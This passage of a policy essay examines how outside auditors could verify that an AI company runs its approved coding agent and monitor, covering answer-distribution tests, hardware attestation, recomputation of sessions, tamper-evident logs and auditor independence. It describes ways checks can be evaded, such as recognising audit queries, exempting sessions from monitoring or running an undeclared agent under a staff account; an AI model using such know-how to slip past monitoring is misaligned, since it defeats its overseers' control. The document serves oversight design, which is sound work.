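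Automatic expiry also requires someone to report the change. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but a company has a reason to call a change minor if it would otherwise lose a favourable conclusion. The auditor therefore needs a signal that does not depend on the company's judgement, such as an automatic alert whenever the monitor's settings or the approved model file change.

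## Technical checks that the declared system is the one running

An alert about changes to the approved model file helps only if the agent runs from that file. The company's launch system records which file it starts, but the company's staff operate that system and could alter its records. An auditor can get firmer evidence from the model's answers, the hardware it runs on, or a recomputation of some of the agent's past work.

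### Comparing the model's answers

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so one answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Many answers to the same question form a pattern that differs between models. The auditor sends the same questions many times to the model in use and to a reference copy the auditor trusts, then tests whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

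Most research on checking which model is running concerns resellers, which sell access to other developers' models and can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. A common substitute is a quantized version of the original model, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. An audit of three of them found evidence consistent with some of them misstating which model they served.

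Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each. Their test counts the positions at which two continuations match:

D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the served set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If continuations match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 8 between the sets, D is 8. It would be close to zero for identical models. In simulations, the test's median power (the chance of flagging a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. Some of the 11 differed more from Meta's published model than an entirely different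 model would have.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simpler questions that ask a model to choose from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often. Suppose the approved model picked the number 7 in 400 of 1,000 reference answers, and the model in use picks it in 10 of 50. If both were the same model, the auditor would expect about 20 of the 50 to be 7. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts are from those expected, gives a p-value of about 0.5%, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models are the same.

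The full test uses five such questions and combines their p-values:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)] over the five questions

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

With the formula, one revealing question can still count even if the others are useless. If the other four questions show no difference and each has a p-value of 50%, their terms are zero and the combined p-value is about 2.3%, still below the usual 5% threshold. A plain average of the five p-values would be 40%.

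With 50 answers to each question, the test's average accuracy was above 99.5% for each of four claimed models. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-off cost of up to $0.96 to build the reference. But 15 of the 16 cases behind each average were substitutions, so the average is weak evidence about false alarms. The test is designed to allow a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so an auditor who ran it daily would wrongly flag an honest company about 18 times a year.

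A company can also fail the test by running the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues tried small changes, such as adding a one-line instruction or lowering the limit on answer length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but some of these changes often made the other three models fail. After larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. The coding agent works under long instructions, so the auditor would have to build the reference with exactly the same instructions. A failure would then show that something had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the model had.

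Substitution is harder to detect when the provider tries to conceal it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that sent only 20% of requests to a quantized version of the model. The test from Gao and colleagues flagged this provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing on quantized versions, even without any mixing. Miao and colleagues had more success with mixtures. In simulations with an even mix of two models, they estimated the substitute's share with a typical error of about six percentage points, and under two with ten times as many answers. These results don't conflict, because Miao and colleagues tested substitutes that were different models, not quantized copies of the same one.

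A provider could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. Fifty requests to pick a number are not hard to spot, and Miao and colleagues leave this problem for future work. For the coding agent, the most likely breach is that an engineer switches to a newer model without trying to hide it, and a test costing a few cents would probably catch that.

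### Attestation by the hardware

An attestation is a signed, machine-checkable statement of which software or model is running on given hardware. It relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the computer's software cannot read or alter. For the coding agent, the check could work as follows:

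1. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the company cannot reuse an old attestation.
2. The processor hashes the software loaded into the protected environment.
3. That software hashes the model file it has loaded.
4. The processor signs both hashes and the random number with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
5. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.

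*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to audit a secret model on an open-source server without the auditor needing to see the model. The processor's signature shows that the published server code is running, and anyone can read that code to confirm that it hashes the model file correctly.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also describes a way to tie test results to the model in use. The auditor loads an encrypted test into the protected environment, and the developer loads an encrypted model. The environment runs the test and publishes the result with a signed statement that includes the hashes of the test and the model. When somebody later uses the model, each reply comes with a statement linking it to the model that produced that result. With this link, an engineer could not switch the coding agent to an untested version and still rely on the old capability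 tests.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times instead matches its run on an ordinary processor without the protected environment.

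Newer GPUs have their own protected environments, which slow models down far less. Cai and colleagues ran a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) on one such chip. The protection reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a loss of under 7% for a model of that size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

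Those figures may not carry over to the largest models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still describes running large models entirely inside protected environments as impractical, because memory is limited and speed is lost. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeated an earlier finding that the protection did not yet extend across several GPUs, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would add this. The most capable models need many GPUs at once, so a small loss of speed on one chip doesn't show that protection is practical for them.

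Few customers can buy attested access to a leading model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon offer protected environments on their clouds, but that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer them through their model APIs. It also found that Anthropic has documented no such service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published a technical approach. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic could have published a design without offering a service. The latter paper also describes a Microsoft service with a public list of approved versions of the model, the software around it and its standing instructions. The invented company controls the servers its agent runs on, so it could set up attestation itself.

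The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and physical attacks are another weakness. Schnabl and colleagues expect encrypted memory to keep out an attacker with access to the machine, but they also cite published attacks on such environments. The survey is more cautious, describing the technology as a guard against hostile software that was not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the hardware. The audited company may own the building that houses the hardware, so an auditor who suspects deliberate fraud would want to inspect the machines as well, though that seems excessive if the worry is a careless engineer.

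An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. The company could program its release, permissions and network systems to refuse any agent without a fresh attestation. This would stop an unapproved agent from taking a listed action under its own account, but it might still take one if an engineer let it use her account.

### Proofs and recomputation

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can prove that an output came from running a specific model on a specific input, without revealing the model. The company would publish a code that commits it to one model and attach a proof to each output, which the auditor could check on any computer.

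The obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system by Chen and colleagues (2025) that takes about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months, and the coding agent runs 10,000 sessions a month.

Recomputing a sample takes much less computation. The auditor picks past sessions, runs the approved model on the same inputs and compares the results. But exact matches are rare, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which varies with the chip and the server's workload. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

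Their method allows for such noise. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that produces the same "random" values every time. If the company records the seed, the auditor can reproduce the noise and calculate for each token:

gap = (highest total) − (total of the token in the log)

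Suppose the approved model gives "delete" a score of 2.0 and "archive" a score of 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 to "delete" and 0.9 to "archive". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the agent should have written "archive". The gap is zero if the log contains "archive" and 0.3 if it contains "delete". One small gap may be due to rounding, but large or frequent gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

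In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the company had followed the declared settings. The method separated a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, and for one of the three models, it missed the smallest change when the reference data came from a mixture of chips. The company only has to save the seeds. The auditor's run also takes less compute than the original, because a model can check a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

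Recomputation suits audits well because the auditor can choose sessions after the agent has finished them, when the company can no longer give them special treatment. The rule of three applies here too, so if 300 random sessions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of sessions ran on an unapproved model.

Recomputation can also expose faults that a check of the model file would miss. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented it from choosing the most likely tokens, so responses to English prompts sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. This could have happened even with the correct model file in place throughout.

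To check a session by recomputing it, the auditor needs the model and complete session records, which the company will not want to send outside. The auditor would probably have to work on the company's premises, on a machine that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared facilities hard to arrange between rival states, though a company and an auditor under contract should find it easier. A dishonest company could also run the approved model on an invented task and log that session in place of a real one. The recomputation would match, and the auditor would find the fraud only by comparing the logged session with the changes the agent actually made.

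### Logs that reveal later changes

The other four conditions depend on records of what the agent, the monitor and the staff did. A hash chain makes it hard to rewrite these records. Each entry gets a code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes every code after it.

In a toy version, suppose the log shows that three flagged sessions waited 3, 40 and 5 hours for a decision. The starting code is 12, and the rule for each new code is to multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits.

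| | Entries | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 3, 40, 5 | 87, 49, 48 |
| Second entry changed later | 3, 20, 5 | 87, 29, 08 |
| Second entry never written | 3, 5 | 87, 14 |

The company sends the last code, 48, to the auditor at the end of the day. A month later, a manager changes the 40 to 20 to hide the missed deadline. The auditor recalculates the chain, gets 08 and knows somebody has altered the log. Deleting the entry would also fail, because the chain would then end in 14. With only two digits, a cheat could easily find another set of entries whose chain ends in 48, so real systems use hashes that nobody can feasibly match.

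The auditor needs a copy of the code because, if the company kept the only one, the manager could change the entry, recalculate all the later codes and leave a consistent log.

If the 40-hour wait never entered the log, the company would still send 14 at the end of the day, the correct code for the incomplete log, and every later check would succeed. A hash chain therefore cannot detect records that were never logged, so the auditor also needs a count from another source. For example, the monitor could number its flags, so that a log containing flags 211 and 213 would reveal a gap. The company could also alter an entry before sending the day's code, but sending a code every few minutes would leave less time to do so. These measures add little work because computers calculate hashes almost instantly.

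Hashes can also tie a human approval to one action. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026) points out that an agent can do the same thing through a typed command, a web browser or another program, so an approval attached to the wording of a command may not match what the agent finally does. Wang's method translates each action into a standard description, including the operation and its target, and then hashes the description. An approval to give a contractor access to a test database would therefore not match a request for access to the customer database. Wang reports good results on 384 variants of 96 scenarios, but the benchmark comes from Wang's company, which sells software built on the method.

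### Checking a whole safety case

Scher and Thiergart combine several of these tools in a plan for verifying that a country's AI developers follow their safety cases. The plan is meant for treaties, but they note that many of the same methods would work for domestic rules. They suggest that a developer might depart from its safety case because following it is technically difficult, requires expensive experiments and monitoring, or rules out a profitable use of the system.

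In one plan, an international body first approves the safety case. Verifiers then rerun parts of the declared training to confirm that it happened as described, and use attested hardware to make sure that evaluators test the right model. They either repeat the experiments that the safety case cites or rely on a log that is secure against tampering.

Some safety cases, including the coding agent's, depend on monitoring the model while it is in use. For these, Scher and Thiergart would keep the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) in a few secure data centres and check that the monitoring works there. If the weights never leave, nobody can run an unmonitored copy elsewhere. The verifiers would also have to rule out undeclared AI development, partly by accounting for computing power. If they could not track the chips well enough, they would rely instead on whistleblowers, interviews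 and intelligence services, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well that would work.

They consider most of the technology immature and suspect that current AI chips are too easy for a determined state to compromise. If verification were needed soon, they would compensate with more access, such as letting inspectors read the developer's code.

Such inspectors would be useful for the coding agent even if attestation worked perfectly. An attestation can prove that the company runs version 12 of the gateway that logs the agent's actions and passes them to the monitor, but not whether a line in that version exempts the infrastructure team's sessions from monitoring. An inspector who reads the code might find that line. Once the company has removed it, comparing hashes daily can confirm that nobody has changed the corrected version, so the inspector has to return only when the code changes.

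### Careless reviews and undeclared systems

Suppose the invented company adopts all of these tools. The monitor flags a session in which the agent copied a file of passwords. The reviewer closes the flag after four seconds because the last 30 flags were false alarms. The approved agent and monitor were running, the log is intact and the decision came well within 24 hours. Nothing in the hashes or signatures distinguishes this decision from a careful one, so the auditor still has to test the quality of reviews separately, for instance with planted sessions.

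The tools also do not show that the declared system is the only one running. An engineer could rent a server, install another developer's open-weight model, and let it work on the company's code under her own account. The company's weights would stay in their secure location, and every attestation from the approved agent would still be correct. As with an unlogged copy of the approved agent, the auditor could find this second agent only through outside traces, such as the bill for the server.

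## Who audits, who pays, and whether inspections change conduct

An auditor looking for that unapproved server has to go through the company's bills, understand what the server could be running, and report it even if the company objects. No existing type of auditor is equally good at all three tasks. An accounting firm would probably notice the bill before an AI evaluator did, but might not see why it mattered. The evaluator would see why immediately, but may never have examined a company's invoices.

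A rough comparison of the main candidates looks like this:

| Auditor | Expertise in AI agents | Audit experience | Capacity | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Limited, though they can hire specialists | Long, including tests of whether controls worked over a period | Large | Consulting work for the same company |
| AI evaluators | Strong | Short, and mostly in testing models | Small | Reliance on the companies for access; personal ties |
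| Security firms | Strong on networks and access, weaker on how models behave | Considerable, mostly in testing defences | Moderate | Other contracts with the same developers |
| Public bodies | Uneven | Long in older industries, short in AI | Set by government budgets | Political pressure |

A mixed team would suit the coding agent best. Accountants could draw the sample and match the records, and AI specialists could judge the sessions. Such specialists are scarce. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most people with expertise in the safety of frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

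METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Hiring constrains it more than money does. In August METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive acknowledged it has struggled to hire enough researchers. At ten minutes a session, one person can read a sample of 300 sessions in 50 hours, so even a small evaluator could audit the coding agent. Keeping permanent teams inside several large developers would be much harder.

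### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how auditors respond to the way they are hired comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire and pay an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest firm's certificate. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit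 of a typical textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that the audit rules applied to. For 240 of them nothing changed. The other 233, chosen at random, came under a new arrangement:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
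2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

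gap = (auditor's reading − repeated reading) / standard deviation of the repeated readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. If an auditor's water readings averaged 0.4 standard deviations too low and the air readings 0.2 too low, the score was −0.3. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

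Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the readings were repeated, only 19% of plants fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. Plants that cleaned up only as much as the law required could therefore account for only part of the cluster the auditors reported. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

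The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported particle levels in the band just below the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the repeated readings.

Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both arrangements at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new arrangement than at the others, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones cannot explain the improvement. An insurer should therefore ask about the contract for an audit as well as the firm's reputation.

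The plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

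The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, auditors at the plants under the new arrangement suddenly reported pollution 0.26 standard deviations higher, relative to the trend, which suggests the bonus may have had an effect. But this compares one year with another, so something else may have changed too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when somebody repeats the readings. If the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, randomly assigned auditors still will not take them.

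### Random inspections in California

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplace checks by public inspectors in California. It compared changes in injuries at 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with changes at 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In a statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs. The researchers found no sign of harm to sales, credit ratings, wages or employment.

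The injury data came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay, so recorded injuries might have fallen because inspected firms discouraged staff from making claims. However, injury costs fell by more than the number of injuries. If firms had discouraged claims, costs would have fallen by less, because staff would probably give up small claims more readily than large ones.

The 9% is the effect of an actual visit. Firms in both groups knew that an inspector might come, so any precautions they took for that reason would have lowered injuries in both groups and would not show up in the comparison. The total effect of having an inspection system could therefore be larger. In Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, Toffel recommended random, mandatory inspections over voluntary compliance programmes. The study compared inspected firms with uninspected ones and did not test a voluntary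 programme, so it does not show which works better.

### What carries over to AI companies

Auditors in Gujarat had a common conflict of interest, because their clients chose them, paid them and wanted a particular answer. The same conflict arises when an AI company commissions an audit of its own deployment protocol. It seems reasonable to expect the same kind of bias, though perhaps less of it, since an AI company's auditors would have a more public reputation to protect.

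Rechecking part of an audit would be easier with the coding agent than with a factory, because a stored session log stays the same, while pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and a second visit. Suppose an auditor reads 300 sessions and conceals deviations in ten of them to please the company. A second team that rereads a random 60 sessions, the same 20% as in Gujarat, has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten.

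The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them. An honest audit report gave it grounds to act, so plants had reason to cut their pollution. An AI company that faces no penalty for a bad audit may not respond the same way. The pollution limits were also numerical, so auditors had less room to argue about what counted as a violation than they would with many of the promises in safety frameworks.

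Researchers in the California study could detect a 9% drop in injuries because they had hundreds of workplaces and injuries were frequent. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and serious incidents are too rare for anyone to notice a change of that size. The California firms were also much simpler organisations than these AI companies. Each had a single plant, according to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

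An AI company could still run a useful trial by counting deviations from the protocol rather than disasters. If 40 teams use the coding agent, the auditor could visit a random 20 and compare how often the visited and unvisited teams misuse the emergency override over the next three months. The unvisited teams might hear about the audit and become more careful too, so the trial could understate the effect of the visits.

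### Favourable reports that missed the problem

An audit ordered by a regulator can still miss major problems. In 2011 Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the resulting order required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. PwC, an accounting firm, assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance. Yet in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, and the public learned of the scale from journalists in 2018.

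In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and changed the terms of the company's assessments. Assessors now had to rely on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than mainly on what management told them. The FTC also gained the power to approve and remove the assessor. These changes suggest that the earlier assessments had relied too heavily on Facebook's own account.

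A client has even more influence over an auditor that sells it other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bundles of loans, and could take a bundle to another agency if one would not give it the top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011) of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

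### Accenture, METR and the question of independence

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consultancy, to supply its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That is many times what METR has raised. The announcement mostly lists tests of models and safeguards, but it also says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

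Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they set up a joint group to help other businesses use Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. NPR reported that the press releases about the evaluation work did not address the possible conflict of interest.

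On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

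Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Nothing public suggests that its fee depends on its findings, but a harsh report could endanger a commercial relationship that may be worth far more than the fee. Anthropic says it is paying for the work directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The argument from urgency has some merit, since Accenture can put people in place quickly and the small nonprofits probably cannot. But an insurer cannot tell from outside how much the commercial relationship would soften a report.

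METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies. It took none for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, although METR approved the final text.

An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still have other ties to them. METR has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and gets free use of AI companies' products, and that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a building with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with others. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence. METR deserves credit for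 publishing these facts, and NPR reports that it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Its dependence on access is still hard to fix, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes.

Companies can also limit an evaluator's work without influencing its opinion. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

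### Whether a market of auditors would help

A growing market might make evaluators less dependent on any single company by giving them more clients, but Scholl expects the opposite in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He was responding to Freedman's proposal that the government set safety standards and license private verifiers, from which AI developers would choose one. Scholl argues that such a verifier would check the required minimum as quickly and cheaply as it could, since a stricter one would lose its clients. Freedman shares part of this worry, and told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" without government oversight. The two disagree about whether a licence would be enough to prevent this.

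The condition for deterring a company from breaking its protocol has a counterpart for auditors. Suppose an unfavourable report would cost the auditor business worth B with probability r. If the auditor instead writes a falsely favourable report, somebody exposes it with probability q and the auditor loses F. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if:

qF ≥ rB

If an auditor has a 50% chance of losing $10 million in consulting work by reporting honestly, the expected cost of honesty is $5 million. If dishonesty has a 20% chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure has to be at least $25 million to outweigh that cost. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000, which would not be enough here even if exposure were certain. Losing its reputation can cost an auditor more, as it did Arthur Andersen, whose clients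 abandoned it. Many auditors also care about being honest, which the inequality leaves out.

The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl's argument better than the cases he cites, because auditors there competed until the price of an audit fell below the cost of the measurements. But in the same experiment, these audit firms did better work under different terms.

### Changing the terms

Assigning auditors at random reduces r, because a company that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one with next year's contract. The company could still reward the auditor with consulting work, so the assigning body would have to exclude auditors that have other business with the company. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. For AI audits, there might be only two or three qualified candidates for each developer after the assigning body excluded business partners and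 evaluators with close personal ties, so the developer could guess which one it would get next.

Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. This is less of a problem for adherence than he suggests. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat made auditors compete on accuracy, and a similar bonus could work for the 24-hour limit because a second team can recalculate every wait. His objection is stronger for adequacy. There is no agreed answer to how easily an agent could fool the monitor, so a bonus for matching a second auditor would encourage both to use the same familiar test.

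With pooled funding, companies don't pay their auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that a leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues give, even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits each year.

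The Gujarat result only partly supports such a fund, because the researchers in that study raised the money themselves and the plants contributed nothing. Whoever runs a fund that depends on a few large contributors might hesitate to appoint an assessor those contributors dislike. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Contributions would also have to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, so that a company could not stop paying after a bad report.

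An insurer could do some of this without waiting for a fund. It could choose the auditor for the coding agent, pay the fee and recover the cost through the premium. The insurer would want to know about deviations from the protocol because it would have to pay for the damage. Koivula and Tlaie recount an old precedent in which, after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. If the policy covers $100 million and the agent could do $10 billion in damage, the insurer will pay for less auditing than the public would want.

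Personal ties need different rules, such as cooling-off periods. An evaluator who leaves an AI company would have to wait before auditing it, and an auditor would have to wait before taking a job there. This makes an assessor less likely to go easy on old colleagues or a future employer, but in such a small field it could also exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. A two-year bar that applied only to a person's former employer would exclude fewer of them than a general ban on former AI company staff. Auditors should also have to sell any shares they hold in the company before they audit it, which may lengthen the wait because employees often cannot sell straight away.

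Koivula and Tlaie also recommend replacing a company's assessors after a set period. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years in a row, and the audits were corrupt anyway. A new auditor who hopes to be rehired has the same reason to please the plant as the old one. Rotation may be more useful for embedded evaluators, who could come to think like the staff they work beside, but each new team would need months to learn the company's systems.

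Oversight of auditors raises both q and F, but only if someone repeats their work. The Gujarat regulator could always withdraw certificates, but it had dismissed the audits as unreliable and reviewed them only cursorily. The PCAOB, created by a 2002 law, decides who may audit listed American companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. An equivalent for AI might struggle to use its strongest penalty. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain, and AI has even fewer qualified auditors. Publishing each auditor's error rate, or cutting the fee for poor work as the Gujarat bonus scheme did, would be a more credible threat.

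The people who recheck an auditor's work also need to be independent. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did this could not audit the plants in the study, so they had no future clients there to protect. A university group or government institute could recheck the coding agent's audits, and would need about ten hours to reread 60 sessions. Rereading would make it risky for an auditor to hide deviations routinely, but if the auditor hid only one, rereading 20% of the sample would miss it four times out of five.

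## What outside checks of AI companies have covered so far

For several years, outsiders have examined AI companies mostly by measuring what models can do or by judging a company's own argument that its models are safe. No outside body appears to have published the kind of audit an insurer would want for the coding agent, so a second team would have nothing to recheck.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes METR's first tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements that include commitments on access. It also quotes ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, as saying that ARC would still have to test the final version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's dangerous capabilities.

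OpenAI later published excerpts from its contracts with assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The contracts require assessors to get written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI said that it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the result. Assessors therefore had no direct financial reason to flatter the company, but OpenAI could still block an unwelcome report.

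These tests were also about models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims that evaluators usually test into three groups: what a model can do, how well safeguards withstand attack, and how models compare. None of these groups covers whether staff follow a procedure.

### Two promises of a compliance review

Anthropic and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, committed to let outsiders review whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2024 framework provided for a review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed the framework's main procedures.

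Neither company appears to have published such a review. METR's *Featured Research* lists three reviews of Anthropic between October 2025 and May 2026, all of the company's risk reports. Either company may have commissioned a compliance review and kept it private. A private review would be of little use to an insurer, who could not tell whether the company had held back a bad result.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

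METR distinguishes between critiquing a developer's case and building an independent one. In a critique, it judges whether the evidence supports the company's written argument that its models are acceptably safe. In an independent case, it decides which facts matter and draws its own conclusion. In both, METR can accept most of the company's description of its safeguards without checking it.

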